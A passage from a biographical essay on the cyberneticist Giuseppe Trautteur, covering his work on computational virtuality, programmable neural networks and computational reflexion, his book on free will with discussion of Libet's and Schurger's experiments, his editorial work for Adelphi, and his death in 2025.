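A simulation reproduces only some aspects of its object. When Trautteur's own program simulated the Battle of Trafalgar, no real ships sank. He held that a virtual machine, by contrast, tends toward "equality without residue", so that it can fully replace the physical machine it stands for. This equality applies only to what the machine computes, because an interpreter is usually slower and uses more energy than dedicated hardware.

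That qualification bears on a familiar objection to machine consciousness, that simulating a mind no more produces a mind than simulating a storm makes anything wet. The objection fails if a mind is a computation, because a virtual computation is still a computation, but it holds if experience depends on the chemistry of neurons. Trautteur did not settle which is true. He worked on the assumption that the nervous system processes symbols, and left open what kind of thing a running program is.

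He hoped that virtuality might make sense of reflexion, since one and the same thing could play two roles at once on two adjacent levels. He also thought the fixed-point theorems of computability theory might be relevant. The best known, due to Kleene, concerns any mechanical procedure $f$ that rewrites programs. There is always some program $e$ for which

$$\varphi_e = \varphi_{f(e)}$$

where $\varphi_e$ is the function that program $e$ computes. In other words, some program behaves the same before and after the rewriting. One consequence is that a program can obtain its own complete text and compute with it. Trautteur described these ideas as vague suggestions and work in progress.

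### Analog computers, cells and brains

If virtuality matters for consciousness, brains must have it, but they do not look much like digital computers. Trautteur spent much of the following decade on this problem.

He first considered analog computers, which calculate with continuous quantities such as voltages. Some theorists had proposed that such devices could compute what no Turing machine can. For example, the $n$th decimal digit of a voltage might be 1 if program $n$ halts and 0 if it does not. Reading the answer for program 50 would then require measuring the voltage to fifty decimal places. In *Beyond the SuperTuring snare*, Trautteur (2005) examined the conceptual difficulties that physical measurement creates for such proposals. He preferred to ask whether any analog computer can interpret program code, a question that avoids these difficulties and that he thought bore directly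 on what neuroscientists have to explain. He returned to analog virtuality with Tamburrini in 2007.

Trautteur reached a more definite answer about the living cell. In *Computational virtuality in biological systems*, Garzillo and Trautteur (2009) proposed that virtuality distinguishes genuine computing systems from those merely described as computing. They argued that the cell's basic machinery has this property, so the cell is literally a computer. In a 2012 commentary listed by PhilArchive, they equated the interpreter that expresses genes with the minimal gene set, the smallest set of genes a cell needs to live.

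The comparison is natural because the same cellular apparatus builds different proteins from different stretches of DNA. But a device that turns each piece of code into a fixed product is more like a printer than an interpreter. The claim therefore depends on the rest of the cell's machinery, in which the products of some genes control how others are read.

For the nervous system, Garzillo and Trautteur offered only a research program, which was to look for virtuality in recurrent neural networks, whose connections form loops. Francesco Donnarumma took this up in his doctoral thesis, *A Model for Programmability and Virtuality in Dynamical Neural Networks* (2009), which Trautteur supervised. The thesis started from the observation that animals sometimes change their behavior so quickly that their neural connections presumably have no time to change. In 2010 Donnarumma, Roberto Prevete and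 Trautteur raised the same issue against a theory that the brain reuses its circuits for many tasks. The theory did not explain how local circuits could be rearranged as fast as an organism reacts.

Their solution was a network whose connections never change but which can behave like many others. In a network of Caianiello's kind, the strengths $a_{hk}$ that multiply each neuron's activity $u_k$ are part of the structure. Donnarumma, Prevete and Trautteur (2012), in *Programming in the brain*, "pulled out" this multiplication and gave it to small fixed subnetworks:

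$$\sum_k a_{hk}\,u_k \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_k m(p_{hk},\,u_k), \qquad m(p,u)\approx p\,u$$

Here $m$ is a subnetwork whose output is roughly the product of its two inputs, and $p_{hk}$ is a signal that arrives on an extra "programming" line. The strength of a connection is now an input, like any other activity. A set of values for all the $p_{hk}$ encodes a particular network, and the fixed network behaves like the encoded network while it receives those values.

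In the ring of three neurons, a pulse travels from neuron 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1 when $p_{21}$, $p_{32}$ and $p_{13}$ are 1 and the other programming signals are 0. If those three signals are switched to 0 and $p_{31}$, $p_{23}$ and $p_{12}$ to 1, the pulse travels the other way, from 1 to 3 to 2. The switch takes no learning and is as fast as the signals themselves. This added a fast way to change a network's couplings to Caianiello's theory, in which they could change only slowly, through the mnemonic equation.

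Donnarumma and colleagues tested the design against several sources of noise and described it as biologically plausible at the level of neurons. They cited evidence that some brain areas perform several tasks and switch between them too quickly for learning to explain. This shows that brains need some fast mechanism, and the network shows that fixed connections can provide one, but neither establishes that brains use this one. A drawback of the design is its size, since a network that can imitate every pattern of connection among 100 neurons, the size of Educanda, needs 10,000 multiplying subnetworks.

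Trautteur's co-authors later developed the idea further without him. In *A Programmer-Interpreter Neural Network Architecture for Prefrontal Cognitive Control*, Donnarumma, Prevete and colleagues modelled the prefrontal cortex as a programmer that sends codes to interpreter networks in the motor areas. They tested their model on the 1-2-AX task, in which the pair of letters that requires a response depends on whether the last digit shown was 1 or 2.

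### Reflexion as a program

Trautteur was about eighty when he returned to reflexion with Alessandro Valitutti of the University of Bari. They began from a sentence in Trautteur's unpublished notes that restates Damasio's formula in computational terms, describing an agent as "processing its own processing while processing an input". This description has the same flaw as his three attempts of 2004. They named the flaw the identity paradox, in which the subject and the object of the experience appear to be the same entity.

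They got around this by replacing identity with simultaneity, an idea they took from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick. He had described a conscious state as one accompanied by a second, simultaneous state whose content is the first. They defined computational reflexion as running a program while manipulating its code, with the two synchronized at every step of the interpreter. Reflexion is therefore a property of the interpreter, which can confer it on any program.

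They built it in five stages. For example, a short program that finds the last item of the list `(a b c)` ends by running the instruction `(car x)`, when `x` has shrunk to `(c)`.

| Stage | What the interpreter adds at each step | Effect at the final step |
|---|---|---|
| Standard execution | Nothing | Returns `c` |
| Tracing | It retrieves the code of the current instruction | Also yields the text `(car x)` |
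| Mirroring | It runs the retrieved code | Returns `c` a second time |
| Augmentation | It attaches a further instruction to the copy | Might also print `c` |
| Reflexion | The further instruction retrieves the code of the whole program | Also yields the program's full text |

By the last stage, two processes run side by side. The target process does the original work, and the reflexive process repeats it with access to the whole program. The program can inspect or alter itself at every step, whereas ordinary programming languages allow this only at particular moments. Valitutti and Trautteur's published Lisp code stops at mirroring and prints each instruction and its result. They had not yet let the reflexive process change the target, and they warned that a complex program might leave too little time within each step for the extra work.

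The construction avoids the identity paradox. Valitutti and Trautteur said that "self" now refers to a pair of interacting processes, so nothing has to be identical with what it observes. But one process inspecting another is what Trautteur had called introspection in 2004, when he said that machines could do it without consciousness. Also, nothing observes the reflexive process itself. Adding a third process to observe it would leave the third unobserved, and so on without end.

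The construction also does not answer the older objection that a system can process its own processing without feeling anything. Each stage adds an operation the interpreter performs on code, and an engineer could account for everything the system does without mentioning experience. Valitutti and Trautteur did not claim otherwise, and offered reflexion as a tool for software that monitors and adapts itself. They suggested that a web service might one day supply it to a robot as a temporary "streaming of self-awareness".

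## Free will, publishing and the last years, 2015 to 2025

While working on reflexion with Valitutti, Trautteur also wrote about free will. In *Coscienza, illusione della libertà e doppio sentire*, published in the Italian philosophy journal *Paradigmi*, Trautteur (2015) took first-person experience as a fact that nobody had explained, and tried to separate what outside observers have established about it from claims that are less secure or groundless. He left free will out of his account, although it is part of the ordinary idea of a conscious person, because, he wrote, it "does not exist". He still had to explain the illusion of choosing freely and its ethical, legal and psychological consequences.

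He called this illusion "incorrigible". Someone who accepts every argument against free will still feels that they are choosing when they order in a restaurant, just as, in some optical illusions, two lines of equal length still look unequal after we have measured them.

In 2004 Trautteur had separated cognition from plain consciousness, and the article went on to separate free will from it too. This does not make plain consciousness easier to explain, because the feeling of choosing is itself an experience. The "double feeling" (*doppio sentire*) in the title may refer to something like reflexion, in which a person feels both an act and their own presence in it, but Trautteur's abstract does not define the term.

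### Necessity, chance and the law

According to the blurb of Trautteur's last book, *Il prigioniero libero*, reproduced on the bookselling site Maremagnum, every legal code, under every regime, rests on responsibility and free choice, but most scientists can find no role for responsibility at all. The blurb adds that daily life would come to a halt if anyone applied the scientists' view to it.

The scientific difficulty is a dilemma. If a person's act follows necessarily from the laws of nature and events that reach back to before the person's birth, the person could not have acted otherwise. If it does not follow necessarily, some part of it happened by chance, which nobody controls. Manzotti (2021) wrote in *Lo scandalo della libertà*, a review of the book, that a die is no freer than a marble, and that freedom could only be creation, a pure beginning.

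Many philosophers reject the dilemma. Compatibilists hold that people act freely when they act on their own reasons and nobody forces them, even if those reasons have causes. Spinoza's idea of "free necessity", which Manzotti mentions, is a precursor of this view. The disagreement is over whether freedom requires that a person could have acted differently in exactly the same circumstances. Trautteur's flat denial in 2015 makes most sense if he thought freedom does require this.

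The law may also depend less on free will than the blurb suggests. Manzotti takes *mens rea*, the legal term for a guilty mind, to mean that a person is free to act or not to act. In practice, a court trying a murder case asks what the accused intended or knew. If the crime was inevitable, a prison term can still deter other people and protect the public, but punishing offenders because they deserve to suffer is much harder to defend.

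### *Il prigioniero libero*

Adelphi published *Il prigioniero libero* ("The Free Prisoner") in 2020, when Trautteur was in his eighties. The book is only 144 pages long and moves quickly. In *G. Trautteur, Il prigioniero libero*, a review for the philosophy journal *Lo Sguardo*, Nencini (2020) compared its method to guerrilla warfare. Whenever Trautteur presents a study that might reassure readers about their freedom, he soon follows it with one that unsettles them.

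The book opens with a choice that Nencini calls "very personal" but does not identify. Trautteur uses it to introduce the psychologist Daniel Wegner's thesis that conscious will is an illusion. He deals with attempts to save freedom before he examines that thesis in detail.

One such attempt is to revive dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body, and reconcile it with modern science. Manzotti dismisses this as a failure. The usual objection is that a separate mind can move an arm only by changing something physical, and physicists have found no gap in the causes of bodily movement where it could do so.

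Quantum mechanics seems to leave room for free will, because it gives only probabilities for some events. Suppose a quantum event in the brain has a 50% chance of making a neuron fire, and a person's will decides the outcome. If the neuron fires 80% of the time when the person wants it to, the will is violating quantum mechanics, and a good enough experiment could detect this. If it fires half the time whatever the person wants, no one could distinguish the will's effect from chance.

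In Nencini's account, Trautteur also responded to the hope that nature is too unpredictable for determinism to be true. He said we probably describe natural systems as unpredictable and indeterminate because they are extremely complex. If the idea of freedom survives at all, it has to be classed as chance, which will hardly satisfy believers in free will.

A system can be unpredictable and still have no freedom, as a short calculation shows. Starting from 0.1, we repeatedly double the number and drop anything before the decimal point, which gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and so on. The twelfth number is 0.6. If we start from 0.1001 instead, the twelfth number is about 0.01. The rule fixes every step, but an error of one part in a thousand in the starting value is enough to ruin the forecast, a behavior physicists call chaos.

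### Wegner and Libet

In *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002), Wegner argued that unconscious processes in the brain produce both an action and the thought of it. A person feels that the thought caused the action if the thought comes just before the action and fits it, and no other cause is obvious. On this account, the feeling of will is an inference the brain makes about itself, which can be wrong.

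Wegner and Thalia Wheatley had tested this in 1999. Two people moved a cursor together over a screen of small pictures, and one of them was secretly working for the experimenters. On some trials this confederate forced the cursor to stop on a particular picture, such as a swan. The real participants were more inclined to say they had intended the stop if they had heard the word "swan" over headphones a few seconds earlier. So people can feel that they willed something they did not do. This does not mean the feeling is always wrong, just as optical illusions do not make all sight unreliable.

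A 1983 experiment by the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet, which Trautteur discusses later in the book, seemed to provide stronger evidence. Libet asked people to flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, while they watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. After each movement they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity before voluntary movements. Because the signal is faint, Libet averaged it over about 40 movements.

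When people had not planned their movements in advance, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active, but they said they first felt the urge to move only about 200 milliseconds before. The brain therefore seemed to have started the movement some 350 milliseconds before the person knew of the wish to move. Libet did not give up on free will, because he thought a person could still veto the movement in the time that remained.

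The 200-millisecond figure depends on people's ability to time their own experience. According to Nencini, Trautteur says earlier in the book that the brain constructs the orderly flow of time, and that this flow need not match the timing of events in the brain. If that is right, it also casts doubt on the reports Libet relied on.

The main later criticism concerns the 550 milliseconds. In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed that the readiness potential is largely a product of random fluctuations and of the way researchers average them. In their model, activity $x$ in the brain's motor system changes at each small time step $\Delta t$ as follows:

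$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + (I - k\,x_t)\,\Delta t + c\,\xi_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$$

Here $I$ is a weak, constant push toward moving, which comes from the instruction to move at some point, and $k\,x_t$ is a leak that pulls the activity back down. The noise is $\xi_t$, a new random number at each step, and $c$ sets its strength. The person moves when $x$ crosses a threshold.

If $I$ is 0.1, $k$ is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.3, then without noise $x$ settles at $I/k = 0.2$ and the person never moves. With noise, $x$ wanders around 0.2 until a run of upward fluctuations happens to carry it past 0.3. An experimenter who lines up many of these movements and averages backward from each will see a smooth rise from 0.2 to 0.3. This rise, which looks like preparation, appears because the experimenter has selected only the stretches that ended in a crossing. If the decision to move is the crossing, it comes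 much later than 550 milliseconds before the movement and may not precede the conscious urge.

Schurger and colleagues tested the idea by playing clicks at unpredictable moments and asking people to move as soon as they heard one. A slow drift like the readiness potential preceded the fastest responses, as expected if people move sooner when their neural activity already happens to be near the threshold.

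It is unclear whether Trautteur answered this criticism, which neither Nencini nor Manzotti mentions. Nencini writes that many later experiments have confirmed Libet's findings, but Schurger and colleagues accept that the readiness potential exists and dispute what it means. Manzotti says only that one can still criticize Libet's conclusion on empirical and conceptual grounds. The criticism would still have given Trautteur little reason to change his mind about free will, because a movement that begins when noise crosses a threshold begins by chance, which is the other half of the dilemma.

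### Two readings of the book

Nencini and Manzotti disagree about what Trautteur concludes about free will. Nencini says he moves toward Wegner and Libet and toward the hypothesis, already glimpsed by Lucretius, Spinoza and Thomas Huxley, that the freedom we feel is an illusion produced by a brain prone to many kinds of illusion. Near the end Trautteur quotes an unknown author: "I believe in free will, I have no choice." Manzotti credits him with taking apart the claim that freedom is merely an illusion, and adds that if science cannot explain freedom, that counts against science.

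Manzotti offers two arguments of his own against the illusion thesis. The first is that a deception needs someone to deceive, and a neuroscientist who believes only in brains cannot say who that is. Trautteur, however, accepted conscious experience as a fact and denied only that it includes free choice. The argument has little force against him, because a conscious subject can be mistaken without being free.

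Manzotti's second argument is that if people are puppets, there is no reason for the nervous system to deceive them. But the feeling of choosing might be useful even if it is an illusion. For example, it could help the brain track which events its own body caused and learn from them. Nencini considers the purpose of the illusion an open and exciting question for research.

Trautteur's own statement that free will "does not exist" strongly supports Nencini on that question, though Trautteur may have softened his view by 2020. Manzotti quotes a line from the book in which merely choosing to take a glass of water "could involve the entire universe". The line may be praise of freedom, but a determinist could also say it, because determinism traces the causes of even the smallest act back through the whole history of the world.

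The book also contains a story from 1941 about a soldier ordered to shoot innocent people. He refuses, has to join the condemned, and dies with them moments later. Manzotti takes this as a choice between values that no calculation could settle, much as a satellite navigator can calculate the fastest or the cheapest route but not whether time matters more than money. The story is a good reply to anyone who reduces choice to calculating self-interest. It doesn't settle whether the soldier could have acted differently, given his character and upbringing, and a determinist would say that he could not.

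Manzotti is more convincing if he means that calling freedom an illusion leaves most of the problem unsolved. Trautteur had said in 2015 that the illusion and its consequences still needed explaining, and the blurb presents the book as an attempt to clear away false solutions. Termini, a fellow cyberneticist, called the book fundamental, partly because it shows so sharply which crucial problems nobody yet understands, despite enormous progress on particular points. Theologians read the book too, and Dezza's seven-page review, *Il prigioniero libero* (2021), appeared in *Antonianum*, the journal of a Franciscan university in Rome.

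### Editing for Adelphi

Trautteur had worked with Adelphi long before it published his own book. In October 1984 Adelphi released the Italian edition of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the American computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book on self-reference and the mind. According to an antiquarian bookseller's description on Maremagnum, Trautteur edited the volume and translated it with Termini, Barbara Veit, Giuseppe Longo and Bruno Garofalo. It had 150 figures and more than 850 pages, and Adelphi had to reprint it by December. Hofstadter's text is full of puns and acrostics, so the translators had to invent Italian equivalents for many passages.

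Hofstadter argued that a self arises from a "strange loop", in which a system of symbols comes to represent itself. Trautteur therefore knew this idea in detail well before his 1991 workshop in Venice and his paper on loops with Cordeschi and Tamburrini.

He also edited *L'io della mente*, the Italian version of *The Mind's I*, an anthology by Hofstadter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Maremagnum lists a 1992 paperback edition. The anthology includes Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think, and John Searle's argument that a computer could answer questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. Cevolani credits Trautteur's editorial work with introducing generations of Italian scholars to essential authors on the mind and computing.

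### The last years

In 2017 Trautteur took part in a panel in Bari on whether AI and cognitive science could "still live together happily ever after". Antonio Lieto, who organized it, recalls in *Morte di un cibernetico napoletano* that it was the first joint event of Italy's associations for the two fields. The other speakers were Amedeo Cesta, Antonio Chella, Fabio Paglieri and Oliviero Stock.

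Lieto last saw Trautteur in February 2025, at a research meeting in Naples where Lieto presented a paper. Trautteur came, somewhat unexpectedly, to chair the session, and his comments were as brilliant as ever.

The Italian Association of Cognitive Sciences announced Trautteur's death on 22 October 2025. Cevolani, writing for its board, remembered his inexhaustible curiosity and a kindness that made every conversation with him a pleasant discovery. A few days later, Lieto dedicated an international workshop in Bologna on AI and cognition to Trautteur's memory.

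On 1 November friends and colleagues commemorated Trautteur at the Italian Institute for Philosophical Studies in Naples. Many people who had worked with him spoke, and Lieto had the impression that they were all struggling to find the right words. Lieto wrote afterward that knowledge as broad and deep as Trautteur's is impossible to find again, especially in an Italian academic world that has become so specialized.
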